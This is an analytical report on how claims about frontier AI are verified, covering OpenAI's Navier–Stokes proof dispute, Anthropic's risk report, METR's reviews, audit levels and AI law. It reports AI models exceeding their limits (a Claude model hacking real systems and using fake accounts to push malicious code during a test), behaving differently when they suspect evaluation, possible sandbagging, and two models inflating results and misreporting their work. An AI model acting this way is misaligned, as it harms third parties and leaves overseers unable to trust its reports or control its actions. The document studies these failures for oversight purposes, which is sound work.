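Checking the proofs in Lean would not have revealed Weil's mistake either. If OpenAI had translated the ten old solutions into Lean in 2025, Lean would have accepted every correct one, and the claim that GPT-5 had solved the problems would still have been false.

The dispute over Navier–Stokes is about where the ideas came from. About 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster and Alpöge had released machine-checked proofs of several related results. The main one showed that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, can break down under a smooth force. The pair had used several companies' AI models, including OpenAI's. They published early because they had learned that word of their progress had reached OpenAI, and Buckmaster apologised for the write-ups.

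Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI may have benefited from the work the pair had done with its models, though he did not claim to know. OpenAI denies it. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company says that a rumour on 1 September prompted its effort, but that neither its researchers nor its AI agents saw the pair's work before publication. It adds that the two proofs differ significantly, and recognises the pair's priority on the Euler equations with a force. It says that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it cannot rule this out. Outsiders would need OpenAI's training data and logs to settle the question.

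Both teams also built on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa in Spain. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explains that their method repeatedly adds small, rapidly varying corrections to a flow, which the existing flow then amplifies. By 2023 they had used it to produce a breakdown in a version of the Euler equations, but with a force that was not smooth. The pulses in OpenAI's proof grow in a similar way. Fefferman called the two men the heroes of the story, and Scientific American credits them with the approach the AI used. Yet OpenAI's paper mentions neither man in its section on previous work, which discusses more than a dozen other researchers, including Buckmaster.

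It is also unclear how much OpenAI's staff contributed. The company says that about 10,000 agents, working at the same time, found the proof in 88 hours, but it also describes a good deal of guidance from staff. Staff assigned different versions of the problem to different groups of agents. When about 100 agents solved the Euler problem without a force, staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used another AI tool to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others, including the group that found the proof.

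The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) therefore describes the proof as the joint work of mathematicians and AI models. That is fairer than crediting the agents alone, though nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that a person supplied the central mathematical idea. OpenAI has not reported a control experiment that runs the same agents without the follow-up prompts, which could measure how much the steering helped.

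### Why correction is faster in mathematics

Mathematicians corrected Weil's claim in days and confirmed the Yang–Mills proof in a month, but Henry Markram's promise to simulate a human brain stood for ten years. Fefferman had set out what would count as a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem long before anyone found one, while nobody had defined success for Markram. A published proof also contains all the evidence for its theorem, so mathematicians can check it without a laboratory or the AI system that found it. Critics would have needed recordings from living brains to check Blue Brain's claims, and they still need Google's confidential designs to check the company's chip-design paper.

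Many of the scientists who doubted the Human Brain Project depended on it for money, whereas Bloom could correct OpenAI without risking a grant. Leaving the error in place would also have damaged his own list.

The speed applies only to checking whether a theorem is true. The credit dispute over Navier–Stokes depends on private records, and the November proof did not resolve it. Understanding a proof can also be slow. In November Alpöge used an internal AI model to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with prime numbers. The proof is enormous and exists only in Lean, and Tao expected mathematicians to need some time to work out how it works.

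A few other kinds of AI claim are as easy to check. If a company says its model has factored a large number, anyone can multiply the factors. If it says a model has found a security flaw, an expert can run the attack on a test machine. Tests only partly check software, because a program can pass them all and still fail in use, just as a proof can be valid for a theorem that is too weak. No similar check exists for claims that a model is safe or that a simulated fly is conscious.

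Even in mathematics, a certificate is stronger evidence for a claim about the theorem than for one about the model. OpenAI had its agents work on every open Millennium Prize problem and several others, then concentrated on the one that looked most promising. The Navier–Stokes proof is valid however many attempts failed, but a customer cannot infer from it alone how often the same system would succeed on a new problem.

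## An outside review of Anthropic's safety claims

No program can check whether an AI model is safe the way a computer can check a proof. In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a 186-page report arguing that the risk of a catastrophe from its models was low. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, reviewed part of the report in October. It agreed with the conclusion, but its main reason, which differed from Anthropic's, was that the models were not yet capable enough to do that much harm.

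### Why safety is harder to check than ability

A single success proves an ability, so OpenAI's agents had to solve the Navier–Stokes problem only once to show that they could. However, no number of clean tests can prove that a model will never cause harm, and one harmful act can disprove the claim that it is safe.

Clean tests do put a limit on how often harm occurs, and the 3/n rule for that limit follows from a short calculation. If a model has a chance p of doing something harmful in each independent trial, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate still compatible with n clean trials is the one that makes this chance 5%:

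(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n when n is large

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A thousand trials without a failure still allow a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million such trials, and at that rate a model doing a million tasks a day would still fail about once a day.

The bound also assumes that the testers notice every failure. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to about 6/n. The bound fails if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, because trials without failures then provide little evidence about ordinary use.

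Nobody can run trials of a real catastrophe, so a developer has to argue from indirect evidence about what its models can do, what they tend to do, and whether anyone would stop them. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, thinks this kind of argument is still immature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that companies do not make standardised safety claims that outsiders can "cleanly" verify or falsify. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but she says it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game those tests.

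### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the models the company had on 15 July. The most capable were Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2, which was slightly stronger overall. The report deals with the dangers of misaligned models, the automation of research, and chemical and biological weapons. A model is misaligned if it acts on aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic lists eight ways such a model might contribute to a catastrophe, including sabotaging safety research, tampering with the training of later models, escaping the company's control and undermining decisions in governments.

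The argument about misalignment has eight numbered claims. Claim 1, the most important, is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to defeat Anthropic's oversight on purpose. This matters because Anthropic's failure to find misbehaviour is good evidence of its absence only if the models cannot hide it.

Anthropic then divides misalignment into three types. For each it asks, in effect, how likely the problem is, how much harm it could do, and whether the company would stop it in time. The risk is the product of the three answers, so the risk can be low even if one answer is worrying.

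| Type of misalignment | Does it exist? | Expected harm if nobody intervenes | Would Anthropic prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes | Low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe, in most situations | Very unlikely (Claim 3) | No estimate | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe, only in certain situations | No separate estimate | Low (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

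Claim 2 concerns misbehaviour Anthropic has already seen. The company considers it worrying but not catastrophic, because the models seemed to be trying too hard to finish a task rather than pursuing a hidden aim. It acknowledges that it would be hard to catch a model that quietly made less effort.

Claim 3, that the models are very unlikely to be severely misaligned across most situations, rests on four arguments. Earlier models with similar training showed no sign of severe misalignment. When Anthropic deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the results were easy to spot, though the company says a hacking incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, has made it less confident in this argument. Ordinary training would be unlikely to produce severe misalignment without warning. Anthropic's own tests before release did not find any.

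Anthropic says that each of its four arguments alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and it combines them to reach "very unlikely". That is reasonable if the arguments can fail independently. But a model that could hide its aims might have passed both the current tests and the checks on earlier generations, so if Claim 1 is wrong, several of the four arguments fail together.

Claim 4 applies similar reasoning to misalignment that appears only in certain situations. It is weaker here because testers may never create those situations. Anthropic adds that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models are not capable enough to do that.

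Claim 5 depends on four steps: a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, some would take place where Anthropic was watching, the company would notice at least one, and it would then fix the problem. Even if each step had a 90% chance of holding, all four would hold only about 66% of the time. Anthropic makes separate arguments for irreversible harm and for harm through customers' use. In Claim 6, which is more modest, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that it could prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned in most situations.

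The last two claims cover what the table leaves out. Claim 7 is that the list of eight routes to catastrophe is sufficient, and the support is essentially that Anthropic thought hard and found no others. Claim 8 is that anyone is unlikely to make a model misaligned on purpose, because doing so undetected would be difficult and few people would have a motive.

Anthropic names most of the weak points itself. It says its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, change suddenly as they grow, and recognise tests more often than it thinks. It also disclosed lapses. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the document, lists several, including a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. This lapse bears directly on Claim 5, which depends on Anthropic's monitoring.

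### The incidents behind the rating

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models "very low". It raised the rating to "low" in August because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

The most serious incident took place in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the model's internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its general releases. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. In one case, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's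 Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

Forty-three clean runs would have been weak evidence of safety, since the failure rate could still have been about 7%, but nine bad runs were enough to prove that the model does not reliably stay within its task under those conditions. Anthropic had not yet examined the transcripts when it published its risk report, so Claim 2, about known misbehaviour, did not fully account for the worst known example.

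AISI's researchers later repeated the exercise in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) found its justifications invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. They found similar but weaker results in other companies' models. They recommend that testers count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning describes the victims as simulated.

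In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own transcripts of hacking tests and disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. The search missed a fourth case, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff came across the missing transcripts in August while gathering material for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

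Most of the 481 million clean transcripts did not come from hacking tests, so they are weaker evidence of a low failure rate than the 3/n rule would suggest. The result also depends on how well the search detected failures. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a first filter had flagged. The company's first search had missed one case, though the company sincerely reported its count as complete.

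Anthropic also overstated what the incidents meant. According to a list of criticisms reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic attributed the incidents to the configuration error "rather than evidence of misaligned goals" in a letter to Congress, and later retreated from this claim. The error explains how the models reached the internet, but not why they attacked what they found there.

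### METR's review

METR published its review of the misalignment argument on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material that the public version omits. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but did neither. METR says it made minor changes after the company's comments but did not alter its conclusions.

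The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of a catastrophe had indeed been low in July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or to training meant to align the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Some of the examples missing from the public version made them think that the company's monitoring, whose strength was one of the report's main premises, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

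The difference in reasons matters because limited capability is temporary. Good safeguards or alignment might continue to protect people as models improve, but a model that is safe only because its abilities are limited becomes less safe with each upgrade. It is also hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, since it may fail a task without using its full ability. METR's reason is still the stronger one, because developers work hard to make their models succeed and have little to gain from hiding what they can do.

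METR's work on Anthropic's risk reports began with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and it had reached this kind of split verdict before. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to commit sabotage, it agreed that the risk was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak. It based its conclusion partly on the model's weeks of public use without a known disaster. At the time, nobody knew that an early version of the same model had carried out a break-in in January. The break-in happened during a test and wasn't a catastrophe, so it doesn't refute METR's conclusion, but it makes the lack of known incidents less reassuring.

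In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of how its staff used the model, and its summary counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report.

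In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the risk had been low in July but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

| METR's review | Anthropic's rating | METR on the rating | METR on the case for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Very low | Agreed | Several supporting claims weak |
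| Automated research, May 2026 | Very low | Agreed | Inadequate |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | Low | Agreed, as a best guess | "Far from adequate" to rule out misalignment |
| Automated research, November 2026 | Low | Agreed | Models may have crossed a warning threshold |

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusions each time, but it repeatedly found the published case for them too weak and relied on its own evidence or judgement. Its agreement therefore does not validate Anthropic's method.

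Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Such ties could make METR lenient. It was not lenient about the evidence, but the ties are still a reason for caution about its agreement with the conclusion, which rests more on judgement.

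Anthropic does not appear to have published a detailed reply to the October review. Its main response to the wider demand for outside scrutiny came on 15 October, five days before the review came out, when it announced that six METR staff would have almost the same access to internal systems as its own risk team. Akinai Kanehiro (2026) reported in a Japanese newspaper that Anthropic would have no veto over the METR staff's published risk analysis.

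However, Anthropic kept the right to remove confidential information, and it used that right. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. That concern is legitimate, but the removals mean readers have to trust METR on much of the case, just as they have to trust Google about its confidential chips. Proposals for audits try to address this problem.

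### When a model suspects a test

Anthropic's argument depends heavily on tests of how its models behave, and models have become more likely to suspect that they are being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (April 2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, would sabotage safety research in a simulated AI company. The models did little better than chance at telling these simulations from real use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that, in about 29% of transcripts, the later Claude Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested.

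In December, AISI reported a much higher figure in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The three results come from different tests that don't measure quite the same thing, so they don't form a precise trend. But 96% is high enough to be a problem regardless of the earlier figures.

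The 3/n rule shows roughly how large the problem could be. Suppose a model passes 3,000 trials, and its reasoning shows that it suspects a test in 96% of them. If suspicion doesn't affect its behaviour, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.1%. If it always behaves well when suspicious, only the other 120 trials count, and the limit rises to 2.5%. The limit could be higher still, since a model might suspect a test without any sign of it in its reasoning.

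A model can consider that it might be in a test without behaving differently. If its behaviour does change, it may act better than usual because it expects scrutiny, or worse because it thinks nobody will get hurt. Mythos 5, for example, attacked real people partly on the grounds that they were simulated. Both possibilities make clean results much less informative, but bad results are still a warning.

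When Anthropic and AISI investigated the July incident, newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum reported that the two organisations disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models recognising the test. In its August risk report, Anthropic argued that its assessment was robust to such awareness. The 96% figure concerns a later model, so it does not refute that argument, but Anthropic would need new evidence to make the same argument again.

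AISI can test unreleased models only if their developers agree. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that in September Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release. The December result exists partly because Anthropic allowed such testing for the next version.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a much harsher verdict, *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuses the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public.

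According to Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, the organisers made three charges against Anthropic. They said it presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage while warning others about it. They also said it lobbied to weaken safety laws, and that in February it dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. Those commitments had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more capable models.

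The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to develop as fast as possible, also signed. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November. Like the neuroscientists' letter of 2014, the statement had to suit people who agree on little else. Few of the best-known signatories specialise in testing AI models, and some signatories, such as Igor Babuschkin and Thomas Wolf, helped found other AI companies.

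The statement is a judgment of a company's conduct, so nobody can check it the way METR checked the risk report. It contains no estimate of risk and no definition of a safe AI company. It is also compatible with METR's conclusion, because a company whose models were too limited to cause a catastrophe in July could still be taking reckless risks with their successors.

Some of the charges can be checked against documents. Anthropic did drop the commitments to pause, but the statement's claim that it "quietly" weakened its pledges is harder to defend, because the company gave a reason in the new policy. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the world could end up less safe (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). The record on lobbying is mixed. Anthropic drafted a federal bill that would have overridden significant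 parts of state law, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says it argued for a stronger version of SB 53, a state AI law, than the one that passed.

Anthropic does not seem to have answered the statement directly, but Amodei had replied to similar criticism in October. Mowshowitz reprints the reply, in which Amodei welcomed harsh scrutiny of AI companies and agreed that Anthropic had made some mistakes. He defended its strategy as a "race to the top", in which a company at the frontier raises its rivals' standards by showing that responsible development is possible. He also listed costly decisions that he considered good for safety, including strong protections against biological misuse and delaying Mythos.

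These decisions are evidence that Anthropic gives some weight to safety, which the phrase "safety branding" obscures, but they do not rebut the objection that staying at the frontier speeds up the race. The share sale went ahead the next day and raised more than $81 billion, the most of any initial public offering.

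## What it takes to verify claims about frontier AI

METR could review Anthropic's risk reports only because Anthropic allowed it to, and most outside testers have less access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the end of 2025 most outside testers could use a model only as an ordinary customer would. Developers usually set the terms of any deeper testing in confidential contracts.

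Brundage and colleagues propose regular audits instead, in which a third party verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would need "deep, secure access to non-public information". In January 2026 the group wrote that such auditing did not yet exist, though it counted METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report among the first audits at the lowest of its four levels.

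An audit would cover the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can mislead people about the rest. A developer runs many versions, and auditors can learn little about an internal version with wider permissions by examining a well-controlled public product. People can easily mistake one version's results for another's, as happened with Meta's Llama 4. The same model can become more dangerous when the company adds a tool or loosens a filter. Even a secure product offers little protection if the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are easy to steal, since a thief could run the model without filters.

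### One claim at four levels

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. The cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors can see | When it might be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Answers from several versions of a model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Already |
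| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals, samples of training data and logs, past incidents, staff in several departments | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The internals of every model, all training data, records of computing use, any decision or process | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, the hardware itself and unannounced inspections | Perhaps late 2027 |

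Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot meaningfully help anyone build a biological weapon. Before testing this claim, an auditor must decide what it means. "Meaningfully" could mean more help than a search engine gives, and the result may differ between novices and trained biologists. "Model" could mean the model alone or the product with its filters. If these meanings aren't settled in advance, the developer can choose the most convenient ones after seeing the results. Brundage and colleagues list methods that suggest how such an audit would go, though they do not work through this particular claim.

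At AAL-1, a small team would spend a few weeks asking the model its own unpublished biology questions with the filters switched off. If the answers were poor, the team could report that it had found no evidence of dangerous help in that time. But a more skilled team might get better answers, or the model might do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The team would also have to trust the company about much else, including how it trained the model.

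At AAL-2, the auditors would rerun a sample of the company's own biology tests to check that it had reported them accurately. They would look inside the model for signs of sandbagging, and use a statistical signature to confirm that customers were getting the same model the auditors had tested. They would also ask staff whether the company had followed its own rules when it approved the release. These checks would catch carelessness and selective reporting in the material the auditors sampled, but not a second model that the company had trained in secret.

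AAL-3 auditors would look for secret models by comparing the company's computing records with the training runs it had declared. They would examine every version of a model, including unfiltered versions made for the company's own staff or a particular customer, and check how well the company protected the model's weights. Their certificate would lapse if the company changed the model significantly.

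AAL-4 auditors would assume that the company was trying to deceive them. Several teams would work independently, inspect the hardware and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues compare this level to arms-control verification and think it might be necessary for a safety agreement between the United States and China.

The higher levels mainly remove doubts about the company's honesty and thoroughness, and do much less to settle whether the biology test is a good one. An auditor with perfect records would still have to judge whether a model that answers questions well could get a novice through the practical work. A control experiment could compare novices with and without the model on harmless laboratory tasks, but nobody could ethically continue it to a real weapon. Brundage and colleagues ask auditors to make sure that tests measure what matters, but greater access to the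 company cannot guarantee this.

### The companies' own rules

Auditors also need a standard to judge a company against. One candidate is the company's own safety framework, its policy for managing catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. The median was 18%.

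Low marks are partly to be expected, since those other industries have had decades of practice. But a company that adopted the best practice among the 12 on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, where such a company would score 75% and the median was 20%.

Independent checking was one of the weakest areas. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Internal auditors work for the company, so even full marks for internal audit would not mean a third party had audited the company.

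Many of the commitments are also too vague for an auditor to test. Companies write that they "may consider" steps such as pausing development, and no auditor could show that a company had failed to consider them. Several companies measure their risks relative to competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking a promise. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

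Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, so a careless company with a good document would score higher than a careful one with a thin document. They work or have worked for SaferAI, a nonprofit, and took their criteria from an earlier proposal that one of them, Siméon Campos, wrote with others, so they were grading companies against their own ideal. However, they published a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores, so readers can challenge any of them. The scores date from December 2025, two months before Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, so Anthropic's score of 34% may no longer be accurate.

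### What the law lets outsiders see

By late 2026, outsiders no longer depended entirely on a developer's goodwill, but the laws differ in who gets to see what.

| Law | Main duties of large developers | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks, and keep technical documents | The European Commission can demand documents and test models itself or through experts it appoints |
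| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state | The public sees the framework and summaries of risk assessments; the state sees the incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Similar to California's | Similar to California's |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Undergo an independent audit every year | An auditor examines the developer's safety practices |

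The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, or $300 million for a company with sales of $10 billion. California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The fine also gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because a precise promise is easier to break.

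The Commission may soon use its powers on a major case for the first time. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about AI agents that had escaped from tests and hacked other organisations. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open in December or January. Officially, it was still only assessing the companies' replies.

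It may not have the authority to go much further. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers have disputed whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and the hacks took place during tests. The article also gives the opposing view, that the companies may have failed to assess the risks of their internal research. If the exemption does apply, the EU's inspectors would have the least authority over untested models, whose behaviour developers understand least. California's law does require frameworks to cover models that a company uses only internally.

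Illinois comes closest to what Brundage and colleagues want. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, described it as modelled on the California and New York laws. Its main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party. PYMNTS (2026), in *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits*, reported that the law makes the largest companies prove their systems safe before release. That overstates what an audit can do. According to Edinger (2026), in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, the audits examine safety practices, and a company can follow good practices and still release a dangerous model. How much the audits reveal will depend on auditors' access, and an audit at AAL-1 would reveal little about the company as a whole.

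### Objections to audits

Cost is the easiest objection to answer, at least for the largest companies. A $5 million annual audit would cost about 0.006% of the $81 billion that Anthropic raised in its share sale. Smaller developers would find the expense harder to bear, which is one reason to ask less of them. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 only for the most advanced.

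Delay is a bigger problem. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's mostly software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the growth during a three-month audit and between two annual audits would be

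2^(3 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 1.8

2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10

The best models would therefore handle tasks nearly twice as long by the end of the audit, and ten times as long by the end of the next year's audit. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine slow-changing matters, such as management, at intervals, monitor the models automatically, and state the conditions under which each finding expires. This is sensible, but extensive monitoring is part of AAL-3, which no company has yet tried. Until one does, an annual audit will often describe models the company has already replaced.

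Companies also worry about leaks. At least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen, and every auditor is another person who could lose or sell them. The proposal would let only a few members of an audit team see the most sensitive material, at the company's offices and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The board, and sometimes regulators, would get the full report, and the public a summary or redacted version. Companies already share secrets with financial auditors and with hackers they hire to test their security.

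When evidence is kept secret, however, readers have to trust the auditor. After Anthropic removed evidence from the November assessment, METR reduced this problem by listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers knew where evidence was missing. Publishing everything might not have settled the matter, since METR says much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations.

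Auditors paid by the company they audit have a reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, wait before moving between audit work and the industry, and work under standard terms so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient firm. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the audited company would have to pay. They also propose a body to oversee auditors, similar to the one that inspects accounting firms in the United States. The Human Brain Project's own mediators judged it harshly, which suggests that payment is not the only influence, but they included known critics, and a company choosing an auditor has no reason to pick one.

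The proposal has conflicts of interest of its own. Several of its 48 authors work for organisations that test or certify AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, and such organisations would get more work if audits became compulsory. This is a reason to be careful with their estimates of cost and feasibility, though it doesn't make their case for audits wrong.

The shortage of experts is the hardest objection to answer. Someone auditing a claim about biological weapons needs to understand biology, AI testing, computer security and management. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialist subcontractors, and that accreditation could help the profession grow. But accreditation doesn't train anyone, and AI companies compete for many of the same people. The group warns that audits could turn into a "checkbox exercise", and a legal requirement for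 annual audits makes that more likely if competent auditors are scarce.

### Measurement is falling behind ability

More auditors would not help much without good tests. Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks to METR's collection and found that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours. To measure a time horizon, METR needs an estimate of how long each task takes a skilled person, and tasks that take several days are expensive to time. For some tasks no person succeeds, so someone has to guess how long they would take.

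*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis of METR's data, allowed for the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the calculation, so this uncertainty has little effect on the trend. But a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 10 hours could then be anything from about 4 to 23 hours. The analysis could not test whether METR had used stronger people on the harder tasks, which might also affect the trend.

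The same proportional increase in time horizon can also be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. How much warning a safety rule gives could therefore depend on the time horizon at which it takes effect.

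The largest gap is in work that no program can score. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Even so, the newest models were "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The tests that auditors most need also take the most expert time, because human experts have to judge each result.

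Scores on tasks that a program can check do not reliably predict how well a model does on other tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own office. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. A customer who relied on the index alone might expect too much of a model. An auditor has to worry more about underestimating one, because a poor result on a badly designed test could make a dangerous model look safe.

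### When the researcher is an AI

AI systems could make up for some of the missing experts by running tests and writing reports, and developers already use them for research. But using them this way creates a new source of inflated claims. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe an experiment in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way to train a language model after its main training. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their methods with a recent one by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI system had seen the paper that introduced the human method.

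On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. It also slowed training, and Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after accounting for that. Fable's method did not improve performance.

Both systems, Fable and Sol, reported better results than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance alone would sometimes produce a higher score. This is the same error as publishing only the best of ten benchmark runs. Their reasoning records show that both recognised the repeats would falsely raise their scores. Fable described the runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups also presented borrowed or useless techniques as important new ideas.

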